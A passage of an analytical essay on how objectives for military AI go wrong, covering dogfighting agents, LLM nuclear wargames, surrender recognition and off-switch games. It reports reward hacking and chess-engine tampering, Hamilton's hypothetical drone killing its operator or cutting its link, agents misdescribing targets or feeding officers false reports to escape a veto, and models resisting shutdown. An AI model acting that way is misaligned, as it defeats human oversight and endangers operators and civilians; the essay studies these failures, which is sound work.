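Here θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. G is the reward for having the opponent in the gunsight, H is the penalty for being in the opponent's, and D is the penalty for flying too low. For the more cautious shooter, G and H are each worth up to 3 points. In a head-on pass at medium range, both aircraft are in each other's sights, so G and H cancel out and the score is about 0. If the agent turns side-on (θ = 90), the first term alone lowers its score by 0.73 points. An even exchange of fire therefore scores better than turning away, although both sides could lose an aircraft.

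The shooters' score has no term for the agent's position relative to the opponent's tail. Pope and colleagues say this is why the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The program that pursued from behind was penalized for getting too close, but only when it was behind the opponent, and the penalty was meant to prevent overshooting. The complete agent beat a human pilot 5–0, taking aggressive shots from the front and the side.

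The three flying programs also gave little weight to the future. They acted 50 times a second, and a reward lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, so a point earned ten seconds later was worth less than a hundredth of a point earned immediately. That may suit a gunfight, but a pilot also has to plan for getting home afterwards.

The experts who looked at the agent's behaviour included a former pilot and an Air Force officer, who watched a few recordings. The team kept adjusting the rewards, but only to win fights. In one version, the team scored the program that made the choices only on the gun terms, and the agent's margin of wins over losses in 300 test fights fell from 134 to 91. Two later versions that restored the terms for aim and altitude reached 119 and 126. The versions differed in other ways too, but the extra terms probably helped the agent win, and the team had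 no reason to add terms for anything other than winning.

The training rules protect pilots and expensive aircraft in peacetime, so they don't fully describe what the state wants. Heron's agent shot down 213 computer opponents and lost 16 times, about one loss for every 13 kills. An air force might gladly accept that rate for cheap aircraft without pilots. The Center for Public Integrity reports the author Peter Singer's view that AI aircraft could be useful for drawing enemy fire away from human pilots. The same rate would look very different with a person in the cockpit, but the simulator's score did not account for whether anyone was on board.

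The simulator also gave each agent information about both aircraft without sensor errors, which made a last-second swerve easier than it would be in the air. DARPA later moved to real flights with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly with pilots on board. In April 2024 it announced that AI agents had flown the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres before it tried nose-to-nose engagements, and the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the closest distances in Heron's attacks. Safety pilots could switch the AI off but, according to DARPA, never had to during the dogfights. The agents may have learned to value separation, or they may have flown under limits that ruled out the old attack. The distances alone don't show which, and only the first would mean that the objective had improved.

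### Winning outside the game

EURISKO and the dogfighting agents won with moves that the rules allowed. In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to win at chess against a much stronger engine. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they act, interfered with the software that ran the game instead of trying to play better. Other models did this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

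The setting was artificial, with an almost impossible task and enough access to the computer for the models to tamper with the game, so we can't infer from the study how often a military planning tool would do something similar. But the models were general-purpose, and they received their task as a plain instruction, just as COA-GPT received its mission. An officer who saw only the final result would have taken it for a victory.

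EURISKO had produced something similar four decades earlier. Johnson describes one of the program's rules, whose recorded value kept rising although it did no useful work. The rule searched the program's memory for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

### The body count

Armies have made the same mistake without software. In Vietnam, US commanders had no front line to measure progress by. General William Westmoreland's strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of success. Officers' careers came to depend on it, which gave units a reason to inflate the figures and count dead civilians as fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. An internal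 army report later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

The body count would have been a bad proxy even if it had been reported honestly, because North Vietnam was willing to replace very heavy losses and continue the war. The United States wanted a South Vietnamese state that could survive, and killing villagers in the Mekong Delta made that less likely. TigerClaw's reward of ten points for each Red unit destroyed has the same weakness.

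This comparison works both for and against military AI. The alternative to an agent with a badly specified goal is often a headquarters with the same problem, and designers can change an agent's score in an afternoon, whereas an army's promotion habits may take years to change. But some officers in Vietnam distrusted the body count and could hold back. An agent that optimises the count would pursue it in every operation, without such doubts.

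### When a commander reviews the plan

Planning software only recommends, so a commander who reads plan A will often notice that it costs 70 and reject it. Review works well when the harm is visible in the plan and the commander knows the war aim, has enough time, and has a better option. For example, a full offensive in a limited war is hard to overlook.

But the objective also determines which plans reach the commander. Suppose the planner compares hundreds of plans and shows the three with the highest chance of victory. One is plan A, and the others are variants that win with probability 0.88 at a cost of 65 and with probability 0.86 at a cost of 60, so their net values are 23 and 26. The commander weighs everything correctly and chooses the last one, so the state gets 26 instead of the 50 it would have gotten from plan B, which wasn't shown. Requiring a varied list that includes the lowest-cost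 workable plan, with costs shown next to the odds, would partly fix this.

The settlement would probably not appear on a military planner's list, and a commander usually has no authority to accept one. Civilian leaders decide whether to end a war, so they need to see the comparison between plan B and the settlement. Otherwise a commander can approve plan B after careful review, and the government never learns that it had a better choice.

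A planner that simulates hundreds of plans and picks the one with the highest estimated chance of success will tend to pick a plan whose chances the simulator exaggerates. An experienced officer might notice a suspicious crew of 101, but not a small mistake in how quickly the enemy can repair a bridge. Running the plan in a simulator that another team built would catch more of these errors than rereading it.

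Human review also depends on what the reviewers want. Lenat reviewed EURISKO's work every day and kept the loopholes it found because he was trying to win. Many of the officers who reviewed operations in Vietnam were themselves judged by the body count. A reviewer who is judged by the same score as the system is unlikely to object when that score is high.

Nobody can review an agent's decisions during a fight if it makes 50 of them a second, so people have to examine the score and the agent's behaviour beforehand and decide where to let it fly. In a 1960 warning that Gabriel quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that people who use machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really desire. People have more opportunity to interfere with a campaign plan than with a dogfight, but they have less if the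 software revises the plan every hour. A commander who approved plan B on Monday could be carrying out most of plan A by Thursday, after a series of small changes that each improved the chance of winning.

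## Surrender as a goal: forcing it and recognising it

An army can take a hill against the defenders' will, but only the defenders can decide to surrender. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *Arms and Influence* (1966) on this difference. An army using brute force takes what it wants, while one using coercion threatens further harm until the enemy decides to give way. For coercion to work, the enemy has to expect harm if it resists and expect the harm to stop if it complies, because otherwise it would see nothing to gain by giving in.

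*Strategic Surrender* (1958), a study of Second World War surrenders by Paul Kecskemeti, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, treats surrender as an exchange. The losing side can usually still fight for a while and inflict losses on the winner, and it gives up that ability in return for something. In 1945 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Japan but left the emperor on his throne, and his orders helped get Japanese forces across Asia to surrender. A military agent that measures progress by pressure on the enemy might destroy the enemy's headquarters and communications first, which could leave nobody able to surrender, or nobody able to tell the troops.

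### What a demand for total surrender costs

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard bargaining model of war in 1995. In the model, war gives each side a chance of winning the whole prize, minus its losses from fighting, while a bargain gives each side a guaranteed share without those losses. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model of ordinary wars to a future conflict between people and AI systems.

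Suppose Blue and Red dispute a prize worth 100. Blue would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 10.

- Blue expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war.
- Red expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from war.

Any settlement that gives Blue between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than fighting. More generally, if the prize is worth V, Blue wins with probability p, and war costs Blue a and Red b, then both sides prefer a settlement that gives Blue x whenever

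pV − a < x < pV + b.

The range is as wide as the two costs added together, because those costs are what the sides save by not fighting.

Suppose Blue has a military agent that scores 1 if Red surrenders totally and 0 otherwise, and that a Blue victory always ends in total surrender. A settlement worth 79 to Blue scores 0, while war scores 0.7 on average. The agent therefore recommends war, even though war is worth an average of only 60 to Blue. It would also reject every other settlement in the range.

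A more capable agent would also look for ways to change the numbers. Red gets nothing from total surrender, so it will accept only if war is worth nothing to it either, which requires

100(1 − p) ≤ b.

At p = 0.7, the agent has to raise Red's cost of war from 10 to 30, which it could do by threatening Red's cities or power stations. Suppose that Red's retaliation would raise Blue's own cost to 30 as well. If Red believes the threat and gives in, Blue gets 100. If Red fights, Blue's expected result falls from 60 to 40. If t is the chance that Red gives in, the threat is better for Blue than a settlement worth 70 only when 100t + 40(1 − t) exceeds 70, which requires t above 0.5. The agent would make the threat at any t above zero, because it keeps its 0.7 chance of victory if the threat fails and its score doesn't include Blue's losses.

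Goldstein lists several reasons why real states fail to reach bargains that would suit both. They may disagree about who would win. If Red thinks its chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.3, it expects 40 from war and won't let Blue have more than 60, so the range disappears. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, especially when power is shifting. If Blue's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year, Blue will then be able to demand between 80 and 100. Red's share would fall from, say, 30 under a settlement today to 20 at most, no better than fighting now.

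An agent built to force surrender could create this second problem even while the balance of power is stable. If Red knows that Blue's plans come from software that assigns no value to partial success, Red has reason to expect new demands after any deal. Blue's government could still overrule the software and sign, so the danger depends on how much of the campaign it has handed over to the software and whether Red can tell how much.

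### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two rival nuclear states, each trying to coerce the other. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

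Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each action a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only a description of each action.

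No model chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action taken was to return all forces to their starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95 per cent figure for threats. Payne's paper reports 95 per cent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

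The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them (27 per cent). Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But the other 208 cases include both opponents that escalated and opponents that carried on as before, so this count doesn't show how often threats provoked escalation.

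No game ended in surrender. Most ended when one side gained a large enough lead in territory. The winners wrote at length about credibility and resolve, but they won by taking territory, which in Schelling's terms is closer to brute force than to coercion.

The rules, set out in the appendices, explain a good deal of this. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game. The other listed endings were a surrender, a simultaneous all-out nuclear attack and the turn limit, so the two sides could not end a game by agreement. Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the damage didn't count in the final result. That removes the bargaining range from the Blue and Red example, since the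 range consists of the losses that both sides avoid by settling. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would have lost territory and received nothing in return.

The rules also gave credit for demanding surrender whether or not the other side complied. One action, the "Strategic Nuclear Threat", targeted major cities and demanded surrender. It moved territory by the same formula as an attack, and counted at full value only if a player had used a nuclear weapon in that game.

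The scenario texts pushed in the same direction. In one, allies would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win an entire mining concession, with "no partial victory". In a third, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. None of the seven scenarios described a compromise that the state could accept. Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, but he notes that the code never made this explicit.

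A person who wanted to win under these rules might not have conceded either, and Payne had no human players for comparison, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first seems. But the rules didn't determine everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory.

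GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. In the mining contest, it was behind on turn 15, the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won. Because the game ended there, later consequences of the strike could not affect the result.

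Two of GPT-5.2's deadline games reached all-out nuclear war because the simulation's random accidents turned the model's lesser nuclear actions into all-out attacks. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories, two of which threatened the state or its government with destruction. Eight games is also a very small sample, and according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, the findings had not been peer-reviewed. Still, real orders often contain a deadline, so a planning agent that looks restrained in tests without one needs to be tested again with a deadline.

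### Earlier and later wargames

Two experiments from 2024 started much of this research. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the first, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, which had no training on human feedback, escalated most. In the second experiment, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

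Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. Elbaum and Panter reran part of the Rivera game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When the prompt told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score per nation fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. A test of one small model is weak evidence for that, and they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. If an instruction about de-escalation can change behaviour this much, an order to force surrender might increase escalation just as much.

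The largest contrary result comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one action for a nuclear-armed state in each of 76 escalation scenarios. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, although nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent. The team put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, but the team has released its questions and the models' answers for others to check.

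The mildest option in these scenarios was "no escalation", so the models couldn't offer a concession. On a small sample, the researchers added "none of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models chose this in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, their alternatives tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, where the listed options were to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. This is weak evidence about war, but it suggests that some models will propose bargains when the format lets them.

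*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing a bare order to win. The prompt described an academic game in which the model's leadership "expects you to WIN". The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and a launch won the game at once. The prompt didn't mention civilians. In one version, the model's side was so far ahead that it would win without launching. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in all 30 runs of that version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that version, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing.

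Language affected how often some models launched. With a Japanese prompt, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. In a separate test with English prompts, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in all four languages, so changing the language isn't a dependable safeguard.

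GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments.

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory over as many as 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Hold more territory at the deadline, or win sooner | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action to a state | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, already winning, in English | Win on the final move | 100% of runs |

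The percentages count different things, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. But GPT-5.2 went from almost never using nuclear weapons to always using them, depending on the task, so no single row is enough to call it generally hawkish or dovish.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar contrast between its launches in Touchent's game and its assessment of a real conflict involving Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), it considered nuclear rhetoric much more realistic than the use of a nuclear weapon, so it seems to have a reasonable idea of how governments behave. It may have launched in the game because it took the rules at face value, and an order to force surrender could have the same effect.

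None of these experiments offered a model a definite settlement and graded its choice by its value to the state. Researchers could do that with the Blue and Red example by offering Blue 70 and comparing a model told to force surrender with the same model told to get the best result for its country.

### The duty to accept surrender

Schelling's second belief matters to individual soldiers as well as to governments. Soldiers who expect a drone to kill them even if they raise their hands have no reason to stop fighting. A force that wants enemy soldiers to surrender therefore needs to recognise when they do.

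The law requires it too. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The protection covers people whom an attacker "in the circumstances, should" recognise as out of the fight, so missing a surrender because of a poor camera is not a complete excuse. The Protocol also forbids an army to threaten that there will be no survivors, which a planner could easily do if it searches for the most frightening threat.

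Pretending to surrender in order to kill or capture an enemy is a form of perfidy, which the Protocol also prohibits. It endangers its immediate victims and everyone who surrenders honestly afterwards.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether an army could ethically use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. Surrender is hard to recognise partly because it expresses an intention, which people can signal in many ways. A white cloth may be a flag or a bandage. A soldier who drops a rifle may be giving up or reaching for a grenade, and someone with a broken arm can't raise both hands.

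Better image recognition would help with the cloth but less with deliberate deception. Suppose that designers consider it nine times worse to kill someone who is surrendering than to spare someone who is still fighting. If s is the probability that a raised pair of hands is genuine, the system should hold fire when

9s > 1 − s,

which means whenever s is above 0.1. At first, 95 of every 100 raised hands may be genuine, and the system spares everyone. Enemy fighters then learn that raised hands stop the machine. Once they fake so often that only 95 in every 1,000 are genuine, s falls to 0.095 and the system fires on all of them, including the 95. The cameras and the rule are the same as before. The law doesn't permit this kind of averaging over people who have clearly surrendered, but a system that calculates in probabilities still needs a threshold somewhere.

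Instead of firing or walking away, a human soldier can shout an order to lie down, keep his rifle aimed and wait for help. A machine could do much the same, and it might be able to wait longer, because a mistake would lose the army a machine instead of a life. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued more broadly that robots can take the risk of holding fire because they have no need to protect themselves. This argument is strongest for a cheap ground robot with plenty of battery. A loitering munition running out of fuel, or a robot guarding soldiers under fire, has less time to wait.

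### Surrendering to drones and robots

People have surrendered to uncrewed machines for decades. During the Gulf War in 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at a US Navy drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. Sailors watching the video recognised the surrender, and Marines later collected the prisoners.

Surrendering to a drone has become a procedure in Ukraine, where the authorities published instructions for Russian soldiers from late 2022. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to the drones above his trench, and their operators dropped him a note telling him to follow one of them to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, by its own account, took a position and captured its defenders using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots.

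In all these cases, people watched the video and decided what a gesture meant. The cases show that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a distant operator can accept, but they don't show that software could make the same judgement. Human judgement can also fail. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a helicopter crew in Iraq in 2007 reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that the men couldn't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.

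Taking prisoners is harder from a distance. An infantry patrol can search them and lead them away, but a small drone can only guide them, and they may have to walk for an hour through mines and past their own side's guns. If the drone's battery runs out halfway, the operator may lose sight of people who have already surrendered.

When a whole army surrenders, the news also has to reach every machine still in the field. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he didn't believe the war had ended. A drone like Russia's V2U could also keep fighting after a surrender if it lost contact with its operator, although its battery would run out within minutes or hours.

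Mutual restraint may also weaken as machines replace soldiers. Goldstein, writing about war between people and AI systems, argues that enemies find it easier to agree on limits, including on the treatment of prisoners, when both have the same things to lose. Similarly, an army that sends mostly robots to the front has fewer soldiers for the enemy to capture, and so has less to fear if the enemy stops sparing prisoners.

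### Ukraine's price list

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, assigns a point value to taking a soldier alive. Units earn points for confirmed results and exchange them for equipment in an online shop. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presents this as a way to send resources to the units that use them best, and has since extended the programme beyond drone strikes to other operations, including reconnaissance and sniper operations. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026), 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026.

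DroneXL (2025) reported these values in November 2025:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Russian infantry soldier killed | 12, up from 6 |
| Drone operator hit | 25 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple-rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 |
| Russian soldier captured with a drone | 120 |

The government sets the values, and Aeronaut says the 120 reflects Ukraine's need for prisoners to exchange. The values seem to influence behaviour. The Independent reports that units in the programme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as the previous October. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the programme, attributes much of the increase to the higher reward for infantry, though more drones and more participating units could also account for part of it.

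This score gives as many points for a prisoner as for ten dead infantrymen, so it rewards taking surrenders far more than TigerClaw's score did, which counted a Red unit only once Blue had destroyed it. Whether attempting a capture scores more than killing depends on how long the attempt takes. An attempt with a 0.2 chance of success earns 24 points on average. That is more than the crew would earn from one expected kill in the same time (12 points), but less than from three (36 points).

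The larger gap concerns soldiers who surrender where nobody can collect them. The law protects them as fully as it protects any prisoner. On the reported values, the unit earns nothing if the crew spares such a soldier and 12 points if it kills him. Drone crews have other reasons to hold fire, including conscience, military law and the knowledge that their own comrades may be captured one day. An agent trained on the points alone would have none of these reasons. Raising the reward for capture wouldn't help, because these soldiers can't be captured. The designers would need to penalise the killing or firmly ban it, and either would require the system to recognise the surrender.

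The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes footage that a unit submitted for points. A soldier throws his hands above his head and begins to run, then the video cuts out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, shows his body in a field. He may have been surrendering, or he may have thrown up his hands in fright as he fled, in which case the law might not have protected him. Officials could refuse to award points when a soldier appears to be surrendering, but they would have to judge from the footage the unit sends, and this video ends too early to show whether he was.

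## Protecting one's own side

Protection has an advantage over winning or forcing surrender as an objective, because keeping its own people alive is close to what the state ultimately wants. But an order to "safeguard your creators" doesn't specify who is protected, what counts as a threat to them, or whether they can overrule the system protecting them.

Suppose a battery of interceptors defends a town where soldiers live among civilians. If its objective covers only the soldiers, it will shoot down a drone over the market without accounting for the civilians the wreckage might hit. An objective that covers everyone in the town would account for them, but someone would have to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar case, in which a collision-avoidance system must hit either a crewed military aircraft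 from its own side or a private plane carrying foreign civilians. Programmers have to make that choice in advance, and the state and the developers may disagree about it.

Sensors also have to recognise the people on the list. Undark describes a hypothetical system from a paper by the computer scientist Neil Rowe. The system learns from American data that friendly soldiers tend to be tall, and then treats short people as enemies.

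How aggressively a system protects its own side depends on how it defines a threat. A missile in flight is clearly a threat, but so is a launcher that could fire tomorrow and, arguably, the factory that supplies it. A system that minimises the risk to its own side over the next year has a reason to attack all three. An officer who orders it to hold fire also raises the measured risk to the troops, so the system has a reason to treat the officer as an obstacle unless its designers provide for such orders.

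### Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own operator. The attack was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that the idea came from outside the military, though Full Fact could not establish where.

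In the story, a drone has to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approves or refuses each strike. Refusals keep the drone from its objective, so it kills the operator. The trainers then deduct points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

The story is not evidence about real drones, but its logic is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per strike and the operator forbids 40 per cent of the strikes it proposes. The drone then averages 6 points per proposal if it obeys and 10 if it can ignore the operator. Avoiding the veto is therefore worth 4 points per proposal, or 400 points over a hundred proposals.

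A 1,000-point penalty for killing the operator outweighs the 400 points the drone would gain, but the drone can still gain them by destroying the communications tower. If the trainers penalise that as well, it can fly behind a ridge where the signal fades, or exaggerate the danger from each missile site so that the operator refuses less often. Exaggeration is much harder to detect than a dead operator, so trainers who penalise only what they have seen may never penalise it.

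Designers could instead give the drone 10 points each time it obeys a refusal. This would remove its incentive to avoid the veto, but it could then gain points by proposing strikes that no operator would approve, such as strikes on barns, which are easier to find than missile sites.

The drone's incentive to kill its operator also depends on whether it may treat silence as permission to fire. If it needs explicit approval, killing the operator reduces its score from 6 points per proposal to zero. Requiring approval therefore removes the incentive to kill the operator, but the drone can still raise its score by getting the operator to approve strikes they would otherwise reject, for example by describing the target misleadingly.

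Hamilton said afterwards that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That is true if the system has this reward, is allowed to act when it hears nothing from its operator, and can work out that silencing the operator would let it act. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular drone could work this out. A drone trained in a simulator that doesn't let it hit its operator would never learn to do so by trial and error.

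### The off-switch game

The drone in the story gains from avoiding the veto because it earns 10 points even for strikes that the operator was right to forbid. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that instead tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what that value is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

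Suppose that a strike is worth +10 to the state with probability 0.6, because the target is a real missile launcher, and −20 with probability 0.4, because it is a decoy next to a clinic. The machine can't tell which, but the operator can. Its options are worth:

- Strike without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Ask the operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking the operator is the best option because the operator stops only the strikes that would lose 20 points. A machine that earns a fixed 10 points per strike ranks the same options differently.

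| Option | Value to the state | Points for a machine paid per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strike without asking | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the operator | 6 | 6 |

Both machines predict that the operator will refuse 40 per cent of the time. The first gains from each refusal, but the second loses an average of 4 points to the veto, so it does better by avoiding it.

More generally, let U be the value of the action to the human, and assume that the human is rational, approving the action if U is at least zero and otherwise refusing. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

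Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value according to the machine's own beliefs. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that U could be either above or below zero. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6.

Whether a machine lets a human switch it off depends on how it interprets the human's decision to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human at the off switch with lightning. Lightning strikes whether or not the machine's planned action is good, so the machine can learn nothing about the action by waiting for a strike. A rational human switches the machine off only when the action is bad, so a machine that serves the human should allow it.

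A confident machine still waits for the operator, but it gains less by waiting. If the strike is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9, so the incentive to leave the operator in charge falls to 0.2 points.

### When deferring stops paying

That margin disappears if the operator gives the wrong answer even 2 per cent of the time, approving some bad strikes and refusing some good ones. Asking is then worth slightly less than 9.7, so the confident machine does better by striking on its own. With the original odds of 0.6 and 0.4, asking remains the best option until the operator is wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

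Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car, shouldn't be able to switch a machine off. They conclude that a machine is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a machine that is too uncertain asks humans so often that it is of little use. In an air force, targets could escape while a drone waited for an answer. The basic game leaves out such losses because it assumes that asking has no drawbacks.

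If the machine's estimate of 0.99 is accurate, the state also does better when the machine bypasses a slightly unreliable operator. The danger is that the estimate is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that programmers' errors in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the strike example, designers might forget about decoys and build a machine that assigns every strike a value between 5 and 15. It would then treat a refusal as the operator's mistake, because its model rules out bad strikes. The paper argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

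Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that even a rational human and a well-designed machine may do better if the machine sometimes acts without asking. In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running its code, the pair's average score is at most 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, their average score is 1.75.

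The obvious fixes, giving the human more information or the machine less, can also backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases in which either change makes the machine defer less often under the best joint plan. A drone whose sensor readings its operator can't see is in a similar position to the machine in those cases. More data on the operator's screen might help the pair choose better strikes without making the drone ask more often.

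The philosopher Sven Neth raises two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, the argument for waiting relies on a theorem about the value of information, which assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, in case the answer misleads it. Second, the machine may misread what the human wants. In the strike example, a jammed radio that reverses one answer in fifty has the same effect as an operator who is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

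Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to calculations like these. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but that doesn't show that they compared the value of asking with the value of acting. The game is more useful as advice to designers. They should reward a machine for what a strike is worth instead of for the strike itself, and make sure the person it asks has information it lacks.

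### Safe people who have lost control

A machine that values its people's welfare could still take away their control over it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a goal of protecting people rules out destroying them but not making their veto ineffective. Usually only a few of the protected people can stop the system, so harming them would reduce the group's total welfare only slightly.

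Suppose a system protects 10,000 soldiers and counts one point for the welfare of each. Five officers can order it to stop, and it estimates that their orders will lower the total by 20 points because they sometimes send soldiers into danger. It could feed the officers false reports so that they never use their veto. Even if it counted this as the complete loss of all five officers' welfare, it would lose 5 points and save 20. Deception would no longer raise the total only if at least 20 officers held the veto and the system had to deceive them all.

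Clark's preprint is theoretical, and its conclusion holds only for a system that treats its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction. A system that allowed for the officers having information it lacked would have a reason to keep them informed, just as the machine in the off-switch game has a reason to ask. The argument also concerns a system far more capable than any existing air defence.

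### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

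The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, listed the classification criteria among several contributory factors. The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.

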